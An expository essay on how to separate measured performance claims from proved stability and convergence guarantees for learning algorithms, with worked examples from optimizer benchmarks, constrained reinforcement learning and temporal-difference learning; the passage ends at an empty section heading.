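# Performance claims and provable stability guarantees for learning algorithms: how to tell them apart, state them and test them

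## Two kinds of claim about a learning algorithm, and how to tell them apart

A learning algorithm takes data or experience and returns a model that makes predictions, a policy that picks actions, or a controller that steers a machine. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, write it as a function that takes a data set and a random seed and returns a fitted model. The seed fixes the algorithm's random choices, so two runs on the same data with different seeds can produce different models.

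Researchers make two kinds of claim about learning algorithms. A performance claim is a statement, supported by measurement, that an algorithm scores better than a named alternative (the baseline) on stated tasks. A guarantee is a proved statement that a property holds whenever the listed assumptions are met, either always or with a stated probability. Many papers contain both, and authors use the words "stable", "robust" and "safe" for either. The two need different evidence, and a reader who confuses them may trust a controller because it did well in simulation, or dismiss a useful method because it lacks a theorem.

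### The logical form of each claim

A performance claim concerns an average:

mean over tasks and seeds of [score of new algorithm − score of baseline] > 0

The researcher estimates the left-hand side from a sample of tasks and runs. Suppose a new algorithm plays ten games with five seeds each and beats the baseline by 3 points on average, but loses on three of the games. Those losses don't contradict the claim, because it is about the average across games. A larger comparison that found no average difference would count against it.

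A guarantee has another form:

for every case x: if x meets the assumptions, then x has the property

A single counterexample, meaning a case that meets the assumptions but lacks the guaranteed property, refutes a stability guarantee. Cases that have the property don't prove the guarantee, however many there are, and a case that doesn't meet the assumptions is not evidence for or against it.

Guarantees that contain a probability are easy to mistake for averages. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, sets out the standard one, called learnability, for an algorithm that sorts items into two groups by choosing one rule from a fixed set of candidates. For every ε and δ between 0 and 1 there is a sample size beyond which, whatever distribution the data come from,

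Prob[ error of chosen rule ≤ error of best candidate + ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the algorithm has at least a 99% chance of choosing a rule whose error rate is within 5 percentage points of the best candidate's. That probability is only over the random draw of the sample. The guarantee holds for every distribution, including those that no benchmark contains, provided the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution.

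A rule can satisfy a guarantee of this sort and still score poorly. If the best candidate errs on 40 percent of items, a rule that errs on 45 percent can meet the guarantee. Sterkenburg calls such guarantees model-relative, and he grants that the classical theory seems ill equipped to explain how well deep neural networks do on new data. His example also shows that the kind of claim depends on the form of the statement and the evidence behind it, rather than on its topic. A learnability result is a theorem about an error rate, and many experiments are about stability.

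### Is a guarantee only an assumption?

The statistician Andrew Gelman has remarked that a guarantee is another word for an assumption. On this view, someone who boasts that his method has a guarantee and a rival's has none is admitting that his method relies on an assumption the rival's doesn't need. There is much truth in this, since a guarantee about the average of many measurements that holds only if the measurements are independent is only as reliable as the assumption that they are.

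In the comments, one reader objected that a method without a theorem also works only under some conditions, but nobody has identified them. Gelman accepted this as a clarification. A stronger objection is that some algorithmic guarantees need no assumption about how the data arise.

The usual example comes from online learning, where an algorithm predicts, sees the outcome and predicts again. *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, an essay on rival schools of statistics, illustrates it with a gambler who watches other people bet before each horse race. No algorithm can promise the gambler a profit, since everyone he watches may be ignorant. It can promise a small regret, which is his total loss minus the total loss of the best single adviser in hindsight. *Sequence prediction under a lying oracle* (2026) gives a formula for a closely related problem, in which the yardstick is the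 best fixed prediction:

Rₙ = sup over all sequences y₁ … yₙ of [ Σ loss(pₜ, yₜ) − min over p of Σ loss(p, yₜ) ]

Here pₜ is the algorithm's prediction at step t, and p is a single prediction used at every step. The supremum ("sup") is taken over all possible sequences, so a bound on Rₙ holds even when an adversary chooses the outcomes. *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds* (2026) describes the version that does not assume randomness as the most common one.

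The objection is right, but it narrows Gelman's remark more than it overturns it. The guarantee still requires that losses lie in a bounded range and that the outcome arrive after each prediction. Anyone can check these conditions by looking at the set-up, whereas independence is an assumption about the world. The guarantee is also relative to the best adviser. If the gambler's regret over 1,000 races is at most 30 units and his best adviser loses 900, the gambler may lose 930 and the guarantee would still hold. When a reader raised clustering algorithms with proven limits on cost and running time, Gelman agreed that algorithms can have guarantees of this sort. He had meant guarantees about the accuracy of estimates and predictions, which typically do depend on a model of the data.

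### Five meanings of "stable"

Algorithmic stability concerns the training data: the fitted model changes little when one training example changes or drops out. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates it with a quadratic curve and a flexible spline through the same points. Delete one point, and the quadratic hardly moves while the spline shifts visibly. Soloff and colleagues turn this into a count. For every data set of n points and every test point x, they require

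(1/n) × (number of points i with |f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x)| > ε) ≤ δ

where f is the model from the full data and f₋ᵢ the model from the data without point i. With n = 500, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, at most 25 of the 500 possible deletions may move the prediction by more than 0.2. Soloff and colleagues prove that bagging, which fits many copies of a model to random subsets of the data and averages their predictions, has this property for any base algorithm with bounded outputs. They assume nothing about the data. For subsets of half the data the product δε² need only be of order 1/n, which for n = 500 and ε = 0.2 puts δ near 0.05, up to a constant factor.

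An algorithm that ignores its data and always predicts 0.5 is perfectly stable in this sense, and useless. What algorithmic stability does provide is a link between the error on the training data and the error on new data. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) restates a theorem of Bousquet and Elisseeff: if deleting any one of N examples changes the loss by at most β, and no loss exceeds M, then the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by ε or more is at most

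exp( −2N × [ (ε − 2β) / (4Nβ + M) ]² ), for ε > 2β

With M = 1, β = 1/N and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.83 for 1,000 examples, which gives almost no assurance. It falls to 0.14 for 10,000 examples and to about two in a billion for 100,000. An algorithm that always predicts 0.5 has closely matching training error and true error, even though both are high.

A learning algorithm converges when its successive estimates settle at a solution instead of cycling or growing without bound. Gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill on the loss, can show all three behaviours on the loss ½hw². With step size η, each step multiplies w by (1 − ηh), so the estimates settle at zero if and only if η lies between 0 and 2/h. For example, if h = 10 and w starts at 1, a step size of 0.15 gives estimates of −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on towards zero. With a step size of 0.2, they alternate between −1 and 1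 forever. With 0.25, they are −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 and so on, growing in magnitude without bound.

Closed-loop stability belongs to operation. A system run by a controller stays near its target state, and returns to it from a stated set of starting states. Imagine a quantity x that grows by 20 percent per step unless a motor pushes back:

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ, with uₜ = −0.7xₜ

and suppose that the motor can push by at most 1 in either direction. Close to zero, x halves at every step. From x = 4 the full push brings it to 3.8, then 3.56, and eventually home. From x = 6 it goes to 6.2, then 6.44, and never comes back. The loop is stable for starting states strictly between −5 and 5 and for no others, so a claim of closed-loop stability without its set of starting states is incomplete. (For less simple systems engineers usually look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls at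 every step.)

Constraint satisfaction means that a measured cost, such as collisions per episode, stays within a set limit. In reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns a policy by trial and error from rewards, the usual form is J(π) ≤ d, which means that the expected total cost of policy π is at most d. A policy can meet this limit on average and still far exceed it in some episodes. For example, a policy with no collisions in nine episodes out of ten and 200 in the tenth averages 20, which satisfies a limit of 25. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes this formulation as trading strict guarantees for probabilistic or average ones.

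The remaining sense is measured stability, meaning that no divergence or sudden jump in loss occurred in the runs made. It is a performance claim. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source language models, defines a spike unusually explicitly. Its detector computes how far the current loss lies above its recent median, in units of the typical fluctuation, and counts a spike when the result exceeds 5. However, the report uses the word "stably" on the basis of rollbacks to an earlier checkpoint. The four training runs it describes this way had at most 1.2 rollbacks per 100,000 steps, while the largest model needed 13.8 per 100,000 in its first phase. The run of the 3.7-billion-parameter model therefore counts as stable, with one rollback and 226 spike episodes. These figures describe single runs, and a second run of the same model could go differently.

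Convergence theory can help explain such spikes. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports an experiment with Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts its step to each parameter. In a small language model of about 10 million parameters, all seven loss spikes coincided with periods when a measure of the loss's curvature stayed above 2/η, the same threshold as in the toy example. This finding describes those runs and doesn't prove that the next model will train smoothly.

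### Why neither claim implies the other

Two hypothetical algorithms, A and B, are run on the same tasks. A scores 90 on average and diverges in 1 of 50 runs. B scores 80 and provably never diverges as long as its inputs lie between −1 and 1 and its step size stays below a stated value.

A's performance claim against B is true, and A's average already includes the run that diverged. If a diverged run scores 0, the other 49 average about 91.8. That one run is enough to disprove the statement "A never diverges". B's guarantee is true but has no bearing on the ten-point gap, because the proof would hold whether B averaged 95 or 30.

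If each run of A diverges with probability 1 in 50, a researcher who tries only ten seeds has an 82 percent chance (0.98 to the tenth power) of seeing no divergence. She could then write in good faith that A "trained stably". The sentence is correct as a report of measured stability but false as a guarantee, and readers can't tell from the wording which she meant.

Which algorithm is better depends on the consequences of a diverged run. If it wastes an afternoon of computing, running A and restarting it if it diverges is probably the sensible choice. If the algorithm is learning to control a real machine, one diverged run in 50 may be far too many.

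### Four questions for any sentence

Lipton and Steinhardt, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complain of "suitcase words", which pack several meanings together, and of technical terms that authors stretch beyond their definitions. They ask that papers make clear how theoretical analysis relates to empirical claims. Where a paper does not, a reader can recover the relation by asking four things of each sentence:

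1. What property is the author claiming?
2. Over which cases?
3. What evidence does the author offer?
4. What single finding would refute it?

A sentence is a performance claim if it covers a sample of tasks and runs, its evidence is measurement, and a repeat of the comparison could refute it. It is a guarantee if it covers every case that meets some assumptions, its evidence is a proof, and a single counterexample would refute it. Mixed answers are a warning sign because, for example, an author who answers "every case" to question 2 but "we ran it" to question 3 has claimed more than the evidence supports.

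| Sentence | Property | Cases | Evidence | Refuting finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The runs were stable" | At most 1.2 rollbacks per 100,000 steps | The named runs | Training logs | A recount of the logs that gives more |
| "The method is robust to noise" | Average score drops by less than 2 points | The noise levels and tasks tried | Repeated runs | A larger repeat with a bigger drop |
| "The controller is safe" | The robot never leaves a marked area | Every start and disturbance in a stated set | A proof | One exit from within that set |
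| "The method provably converges" | Estimates settle at a minimum | Every convex loss that has a minimum and curvature at most h, with step size below 2/h | A proof | One such loss on which it cycles |

The entries depend on the sentence, so they would differ for another author's "stable" or "robust". If a sentence says "stable", the author must choose one of the five meanings before question 2 makes sense. A claim that an algorithm is "robust" is incomplete until the author says what varies and by how much.

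"Safe" can describe claims of different strength. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) distinguishes three levels: the system is guaranteed to satisfy its constraints, it satisfies them with a stated probability, or the algorithm has an incentive to satisfy them but may still break them. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), hard constraints suit cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a car crash, but they require accurate models and some tolerance for overcautious behaviour. Soft constraints suit exploration in simulation, or limits that a system can exceed and recover from.

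The word "provably" implies that there is a theorem, but the reader has to check which property the theorem covers. A paper that describes "a provably convergent, safe controller" may contain a proof only of convergence.

### The test on a real abstract

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, present an algorithm called IP3O for tasks with a cost limit. Many earlier penalty methods, they argue, penalise a policy only once it has broken the limit. IP3O also gives a bonus for staying below it, and the bonus levels off so that the policy does not become too timid to reach its goal. Training minimises

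reward loss + η × Σ CELU(expected cost − limit)

where η sets the weight of the penalty, and CELU(x) equals x above zero and α(exp(x/α) − 1) below it.

The title mentions safer actions. The property is a cost under the limit, which is usually 25, and the cases are simulated robots and vehicles in three families of benchmark tasks. The evidence comes from training runs that compare IP3O with other algorithms, so this is a performance claim. IP3O had the fewest violations overall in two of the three families and slightly more than the best rival in the third, Safety Gymnasium, where the policy frequently broke the limit when α was set to 0.1. Those violations don't refute the comparative claim, but they would refute a claim that IP3O always keeps to the limit.

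Hazra and colleagues also write in the abstract that a growing penalty serves "to stabilize training dynamics". This claim is about measured stability, and they set no threshold for it, so question 4 has no clear answer.

The abstract closes with "theoretical guarantees", in the form of a bound on the worst-case error of the optimality achieved. The bound is

√(2δ)γε_R/(1 − γ) + η × Σ [ √(2δ)γε_C/(1 − γ) + |α log h| ]

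Here δ measures how far the policy moves in one update, γ is the discount on later rewards and costs, ε_R and ε_C measure how much the update can change reward and cost, and h is a cutoff at which the bonus stops. The formula bounds the gap in loss between IP3O's policy and the best one. A policy can satisfy this bound and still exceed the cost limit, so a reader who combines "safer" in the title with "worst-case" in the abstract will infer a worst-case safety guarantee that the paper doesn't state. The bound may also allow a large gap. With the published settings γ = 0.99 and η = 20, and an assumed δ of 0.01, the formula multiplies ε_C by 280. The experiments also ran without the cutoff h, and the last term grows without limit as h shrinks to zero.

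A theorem in the body of the paper is closer to a safety guarantee. Hazra and colleagues state that if η is at least as large as λ, the rate at which the best achievable reward improves as the limit loosens, and the policies approach some final policy, then that policy solves the original constrained problem. Their proof has a faulty step, because it needs η × CELU(x) ≥ λx for costs below the limit, and this can fail. With η = 20, α = 0.5, λ = 1 and x = −0.1, the left side is −1.81 and the right side is −0.1. The bonus can push the policy's cost further below the limit than the best solution's, as Hazra and colleagues acknowledge when they derive their error bound. For a single constraint and η strictly above λ, the safety part of the argument still holds, so a policy that exactly minimises IP3O's loss keeps to the limit. The frequent violations in Safety Gymnasium do not contradict this,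 because training stopped after a fixed number of updates and the paper does not show that it had reached an exact minimum.

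## Stating and testing a claim of better performance

A performance claim concerns an average over tasks and runs, so nobody can check it without knowing which tasks, which runs and which rival. "Our optimizer trains language models twice as fast" leaves out nearly all of this. A complete claim names:

- the tasks, and how the researcher chose them
- the metric, for example accuracy, or loss on held-out text
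- the baseline, and how much tuning it received compared with the new algorithm
- the scale, meaning the size of the model and the amount of training data
- the number of seeds per algorithm
- an interval around the difference in scores
- the point in training at which the researcher compared the scores

In published comparisons of optimizers, changing the tuning, the scale or the moment of comparison has been enough to change which optimizer performed best, even though most of these details look minor.

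### How many seeds a difference needs

Suppose algorithm A averages 82 and algorithm B averages 80, each over five seeds, and the scores of each have a standard deviation of 3. The standard error of the difference between the two means is

3 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 1.9

For two groups of five runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.3 standard errors to either side, which gives 2 ± 4.4. A could be anywhere from 2.4 points worse than B to 6.4 points better. The researcher can write that A scored 2 points higher in these runs, but can't yet claim that A is the better algorithm.

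How many seeds would she need? If the true difference is 2 points and she wants an 80% chance of detecting it (the power of the test), the usual approximation is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² / 2² ≈ 35 seeds per algorithm

where 1.96 belongs to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power. A true difference of 1 point would take about 140. With five seeds she has only about a 15% chance of detecting the 2 points. Worse, with this spread a five-seed experiment reaches significance only if it happens to show a gap of at least 4.4 points, more than twice the real one. If researchers publish only the significant results of such small experiments, the published gains will be too large.

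Running A and B on the same seeds can reduce the number of runs needed. If their results on the same seed have a correlation of 0.8, for example, about ten pairs of runs are enough. Testing many algorithms increases the number needed, because each test adds another chance of a false positive. If ten algorithms that are no better than the baseline are each tested against it at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significantly better can be as high as one in five.

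All these intervals cover only the variation between seeds on the tasks tried, so running thirty-five seeds on one game gives a precise estimate for that game only.

### An untuned baseline can account for the whole gain

Large language models are too expensive to train with 35 seeds, and comparisons of their optimizers have had a more basic problem. An optimizer turns the gradient of the loss into a change in the model's parameters. The standard choice is AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Many papers have proposed replacements, typically claiming speedups of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold speedup means reaching the same loss with half the training data. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW with ten of these replacements and found much smaller gains.

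They trained models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The amount of data ranged from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" ratio, which is about 20 tokens (fragments of words) per parameter. At the largest size, they tested only AdamW and three other optimizers. The main metric was the loss on held-out English web text at the end of training.

Wen and colleagues put most of their work into tuning. For each optimizer, they chose a grid of values for every setting, such as the learning rate (the step size), the weight decay and the batch size (the amount of text per step). They varied one setting at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no single change helped. This procedure, called coordinate descent, can miss improvements that require changing two settings at once. For AdamW on a 300-million-parameter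 model, a longer warm-up and a smaller batch cut the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. Tuned Muon, one of the strongest rivals, reached 3.224 at the same size and data ratio. Tuning AdamW therefore lowered the loss by 0.035, almost as much as the further 0.039 gained by switching to tuned Muon.

A full search of this kind takes too much compute for large models, so after the first six combinations of model size and data, Wen and colleagues tuned only the settings whose best value changed with scale. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they predicted the best values from a formula fitted to the smaller models. A full search for AdamW at that size and the lowest data ratio found no settings that beat the predicted ones by more than 0.003.

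To express a gain as a speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss as a function of training data and read off how much data AdamW would need to match the rival:

speedup = tokens AdamW needs for the rival's loss / tokens the rival used

A comparison of optimizers by training tokens can give a different result from one by hours, because some optimizers take more computing per step. Those that treat the weights as whole matrices, such as Muon, do, but a good implementation keeps the extra computing below 10 percent.

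Several of the earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Wen and colleagues sped up AdamW by up to a factor of two on a model of about 100 million parameters by tuning only the learning rate. A new optimizer that is twice as fast as AdamW with the untuned recipe may therefore have no advantage over tuned AdamW.

No rival exceeded 1.4 times the tuned baseline. The matrix-based optimizers reached about 1.3 times the baseline on models of up to 520 million parameters, but this fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion.

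Giving every optimizer the same settings does not make the comparison fair either. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW, so a shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. Even a small tuning error can erase an optimizer's lead. On a 520-million-parameter model, doubling the learning rate of the Soap optimizer raised its loss from 2.899 to 2.906, the same loss as the Mars optimizer.

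Which optimizer looks better can also depend on when in training they are compared. Training runs usually end with the learning rate falling towards zero, and the loss drops as it falls. Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross during this phase, sometimes more than once. One weight decay setting gave faster progress early on and then a plateau. They recommend comparing only finished runs, and point out that one influential comparison between Muon and AdamW used models whose learning rate had not fully decayed, which may have favoured Muon.

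### How solid is the 1.1?

At 1.2 billion parameters and eight times the Chinchilla ratio, AdamW finished with a loss of 2.752 and Muon with 2.748. The last doubling of the data had lowered AdamW's loss by only 0.035, so the gap of 0.004 matches the gain from roughly a tenth more data, which gives the figure of 1.1.

The results tables list a single loss for each configuration, without an interval. If a change of seed can move a loss by 0.002 or 0.003, the 1.1 could easily be 1.0 or 1.2. Muon was also ahead at the three smaller amounts of data (by 0.019, 0.009 and 0.007), so its lead is unlikely to be pure luck. The safest conclusion is that Muon has a small advantage at this size. That advantage didn't carry over to ten downstream tests of language and reasoning, where AdamW averaged 67.15 and Muon 66.98.

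Wen and colleagues also extrapolate their fitted curves to 7 billion parameters, where they predict that Muon will end up slightly worse than AdamW. The difference calculated from the published coefficients is about 0.002, which is smaller than the typical errors of the two fits (0.003 and 0.005). The prediction is therefore too uncertain to quote as a finding.

A complete statement of the result at 1.2 billion parameters might read: "After 193 billion training tokens, with the learning rate fully decayed, Muon reached a loss of 2.748 on held-out English web text and AdamW reached 2.752. We ran each optimizer once, with settings chosen from searches on smaller models, and did not measure the variation between seeds." A reader can see what would overturn this claim more easily than with "Muon is 1.1 times faster".

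### Two careful benchmarks with different winners

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested a largely overlapping set of optimizers with comparable care. They trained about 2,900 models, mostly of 124 to 720 million parameters, and used roughly 30,000 hours of GPU time. On the 720-million-parameter models the winners were AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW, and Mars. Both beat Muon, whereas Muon beats Mars in the other benchmark. (AdEMAMix was not among the ten rivals there.)

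Wen and colleagues offer two explanations, the first of which is batch size. Semenov and colleagues used batches of about 20,000 to 100,000 tokens in their most heavily tuned experiments, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches make the gradient noisy, which should favour optimizers designed to average out noise, such as Mars and AdEMAMix.

This fits the evidence badly. Semenov and colleagues found that Mars did poorly with their smallest batches and improved as the batches grew, ranking second at 262,000 tokens per batch. It still ranked near the top when they trained a model with 720 million parameters on batches of a million tokens.

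The second explanation, tuning, seems more plausible. Semenov and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 on their larger models and carried some of these rates over from smaller models without a new search. Wen and colleagues searched again at 520 million parameters and usually found the best rates between 0.004 and 0.008. They also gave Muon a separate learning rate for the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. Repeating the 720-million-parameter comparison with higher learning rates would test this explanation directly.

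Rankings also changed with training length in the study by Semenov and colleagues. With small batches and one billion tokens of training, six other optimizers beat AdamW on the smallest model. In longer runs, AdamW closed much of the gap and AdEMAMix performed best. Researchers who stopped at one billion tokens could honestly have reported a different winner.

The results of the two benchmarks can both be correct for the particular batch sizes, learning rates and amounts of data used. They contradict each other only if someone drops those conditions and writes "Muon is better than Mars".

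### A follow-up that claims a lasting speedup

The decline to 1.1 times applies to the optimizers as Wen and colleagues ran them. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, propose a modification called Hyperball, which replaces weight decay. It holds the overall size of each weight matrix W at its initial value R and lets only the direction change:

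new W = R × Normalize( W − ηR × Normalize(u) )

Here u is the update that Adam or Muon computes, η is the learning rate, and Normalize scales a matrix to size 1. The learning rate then directly sets how far the weights turn at each step. With ordinary weight decay, how far they turn also depends on their current size.

At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball showed a speedup of 20 to 30 percent across one to eight times the Chinchilla ratio, and the advantage grew with longer training. Muon with ordinary weight decay gained about 10 percent.

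The introduction describes the 20 to 30 percent as a gain over Muon with weight decay, but the figure is relative to AdamW in the method section and the results. If AdamW is the baseline, the gain over ordinary Muon is only about 9 to 18 percent (1.2/1.1 to 1.3/1.1).

Other results in the Hyperball paper are mixed. On a public benchmark that counts training steps, Adam with Hyperball took 4,875 steps to reach a slightly lower loss than AdamW reached in 5,625. For Muon, both versions took 3,325 steps, and the losses were 3.2782 with Hyperball and 3.2790 without. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball ended with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's. That would be a large gap, but Wen and colleagues chose the settings for both runs by hand, so the result is open to the same doubt that the first paper raised about earlier claims. The evidence for a lasting speedup is promising at 1.2 billion parameters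 and weak above that.

### What one run without loss spikes can show

Claims of smooth training are also performance claims and need the same details. Kimi K2 is a large language model trained with Muon-clip, a variant of Muon, and Wen and colleagues call it the notable exception to the general reluctance to adopt new optimizers. If the log of a run on that scale contains no loss spike, what can we conclude?

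The log shows that the optimizer can complete such a run without a spike, at least as the developers defined one. This refutes the claim that spikes are unavoidable at that scale, and it may be all that a team with a budget for one run wants to know. The definition matters, though, because a run with few rollbacks can still contain many spikes.

A single run can't show how often spikes occur. If n independent runs are all free of spikes, the 95% upper limit on the chance that the next one has a spike is

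1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For one run this limit is 95 percent, which excludes almost nothing. For ten runs it is 26 percent, and lowering it to 5 percent takes 59 runs.

Steps can't be counted in place of runs, because all the steps in a run share one seed, one order of the data and one set of hyperparameters. If spikes occurred at random at a constant rate, 100,000 steps without one would put that rate below about 3 per 100,000, but the rate may change as training goes on. In a run planned for 256,000 steps, Semenov and colleagues saw the optimizer Sophia diverge shortly after step 130,000, so the same run would have looked stable if it had ended at step 128,000.

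The claim must also state the learning rate. When Wen and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter models with AdamW, the final loss was 2.905 at a learning rate of 0.002 and 2.916 at 0.004. At 0.008, training failed, with a final loss of 7.347. A team that reported only the first two runs could call AdamW stable, which would be true at those two learning rates but not at 0.008.

Nor can one clean run show that the clipping deserves the credit. That takes runs without clipping that are otherwise identical, and some of them have to spike. Even if every run without clipping spiked and every run with it stayed clean, a standard exact test would need four runs of each kind to reach the 5% level. At the scale of the largest models nobody will pay for eight runs, so the comparison has to use smaller models, and the claim should then name the smaller size. (Proofs that Adam or Muon fail to converge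 on certain specially constructed losses are a separate matter, and a clean log neither confirms nor refutes them.)

### Testing a model and testing an algorithm

A paper that reports "logistic regression performs well on this problem" often rests on one model, trained once and scored on held-out data. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, point out that such a score answers a question about the model and leaves open the question about the algorithm. They define two quantities:

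risk of the fitted model = its average loss on new data

risk of the algorithm = the average of that risk over random training sets of size n and random seeds

A company that wants to deploy a particular model needs a claim about that model, but a researcher who recommends an algorithm needs a claim about the algorithm, because other people will train it on their own data.

The first is easy to estimate. If a model gets 10 percent of 1,000 held-out examples wrong, its true error rate is 10 percent, give or take about 2 points, whatever algorithm produced the model.

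For the second, Luo and Barber prove a limit on any "black-box" test, which can run the algorithm any number of times, on real or invented data, but has no access to its code. The test must have at most a 5 percent chance of certifying a bad algorithm, whatever the algorithm and the data distribution. In their example, the task is to predict a label that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the test checks whether the algorithm beats guessing. If the researcher has only n + 1 examples, enough for a training set of n and one test point, even an algorithm that never makes a mistake passes only about 10 percent of the time.

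An imaginary algorithm shows why. It works perfectly unless its training set contains a certain rare kind of example, in which case its model gets everything wrong. If half of all training sets contain such an example, the algorithm's risk is 50 percent, no better than guessing. But half the time the researcher's data contain no such example, and she can't distinguish this algorithm from a perfect one. To keep false certificates below 5 percent overall, her test can certify the algorithm in at most 10 percent of those cases. A perfect algorithm would produce the same results as in those cases, so it too would pass at most 10 percent of the time.

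More data help because the rare kind has more chances to appear. With N examples, the limit on power for the perfect algorithm is about 5 percent × 2^(N/n), which reaches 80 percent when N is four times n. For an algorithm that errs on 40 percent of cases, any test of this kind needs at least about 15 times n examples to reach 80 percent power. The simple test that Luo and Barber describe, which trains on separate batches and checks one prediction per batch, would need about 150 batches for the same algorithm.

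Comparisons between two algorithms face a similar limit, roughly

power ≤ 5% × (1 + Δ/Δmax)^(N/n)

where Δ is the true average advantage and Δmax is the largest advantage that any model could have over another. If Δ is 1 percent of Δmax, reaching 80 percent power takes at least 280 times n. If the loss has no upper bound, and the possible inputs or outputs are infinitely many, a black-box test of a single algorithm's risk does no better than chance.

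Extra seeds do not get round this. They average over the algorithm's own random choices, but every run still uses the same data. Assuming algorithmic stability doesn't help much either. Luo and Barber show that the limit stays the same unless the stability is so strong that all training sets of size n give models with almost the same risk. In that case, testing one model amounts to testing the algorithm. (Whether experiments can establish that an algorithm is stable is a further problem.)

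The calculation that 35 seeds are enough in the example with scores of 82 and 80 applies to fixed tasks and assumes that the scores roughly follow a bell curve, without rare failures. Suppose instead that A averages 82 when training succeeds but, like the algorithm A of the previous section, diverges in one run in 50 and then scores 0. Its real lead over B is then about 0.4 points rather than 2, and a test with 35 seeds will include no diverging run about half the time.

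## Stating a guarantee so that it can be checked

The claim "temporal-difference learning converges" is true only under some conditions. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a basic reinforcement learning method for estimating the value of a state, which is the expected total discounted reward from following a policy from that state onwards. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the state it has left towards a target, which is the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the state it has reached. Because the target includes one of the algorithm's own estimates, errors can compound.

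### TD can diverge with only two states

Suppose state 1 leads to state 2 and every reward is zero, so the true value of both states is 0. The algorithm estimates a state's value by multiplying a single weight w by the state's feature. The feature is 1 for state 1 and 2 for state 2, so the estimates are w and 2w. The discount is 0.99, the step size is 0.1, and the algorithm updates from state 1 only.

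The TD error is the target minus the current estimate:

TD error = 0 + 0.99 × 2w − w = 0.98w

TD adds to the weight the step size times this error times the feature of state 1:

new w = w + 0.1 × 0.98w × 1 = 1.098w

Raising w by 1 raises the estimate by 1 but the target by 1.98, so each update widens the gap between them. After 100 steps w has grown about 11,500-fold, although the correct value is w = 0. A smaller step size only slows the growth, because each step multiplies w by 1 + 0.98α, which is above 1 for every positive step size α.

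TD goes wrong here because it treats the target as fixed, when in fact the target moves with w. Gradient TD methods take that movement into account. They minimise half the mean square of the projected Bellman error, which is the part of the average TD error that the features can represent. With one feature and one updated state the features can represent all of it, so the quantity to minimise is

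½ × (0.98w)²

Its slope is 0.98² × w = 0.9604w, and one step of exact gradient descent gives

new w = w − 0.1 × 0.9604w ≈ 0.904w

After 100 steps, about 0.00004 of the original weight is left.

Exact descent needs averages over all transitions, which a learner doesn't have. GTD2, a gradient TD algorithm from 2009, therefore keeps a second weight y that tracks the TD error. In the example, y moves towards 0.98w while each step subtracts 0.098y from w. Once y reaches 0.98w, each step again multiplies w by 0.904.

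Convergence depends on the source of the data as well as the update rule. Suppose state 2 leads back to state 1 and plain TD updates w from both. From state 2, the TD error is 0.99w − 2w = −1.01w and the feature is 2, so the update multiplies w by 1 − 0.1 × 2 × 1.01 = 0.798. A round trip multiplies w by 1.098 × 0.798 ≈ 0.876, so w shrinks to zero over repeated trips. Data are on-policy if each state appears as often as the evaluated policy visits it, and off-policy otherwise. TD converges here with on-policy data, although it diverged in the off-policy version with the same features, discount and step size.

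### The parts of a checkable guarantee

A reader can check a convergence guarantee against a case like this one only if it states:

- the property, including what the algorithm converges to
- the cases covered: which environments, which features and which sources of data
- the exact algorithm, with its step sizes and any extra operations
- every assumption
- the rate of convergence and its constants, or the fact that the proof gives none
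- what the guarantee leaves uncovered

Extra operations can change what a guarantee means. Many proofs about TD add a projection, which pulls the weights back whenever they leave a ball of radius R. With R = 100 and a starting weight of w = 1, the weight in the off-policy example reaches 100 at the 50th step and stays there. "The weight remains bounded" and "the weight converges" would both be true guarantees for this algorithm, but the estimate for state 1 would be 100 instead of 0.

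Convergence rates also hold only under certain conditions. Kim, Toulis and Laber (2025), in *Stabilizing Temporal Difference Learning via Implicit Stochastic Recursion*, compared six earlier bounds on the error of TD after n steps. Four require a step size tuned to properties of the environment that users seldom know, such as how quickly it forgets its starting state. Four, though not the same four, hold only after a number of steps that also depends on the environment. They remove both conditions by changing the update rule, but their own bound requires a projection.

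The rate makes a large practical difference. For TDC, a close relative of GTD2, some published bounds on the mean squared error shrink like 1/n and others like 1/n^(2/3). Cutting the bound to a tenth takes 10 times as many steps at the first rate and about 32 times as many at the second. To work out how many steps are enough, a user also needs the constant, and a very large constant can make a correct bound useless.

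### Which guarantees exist for TD

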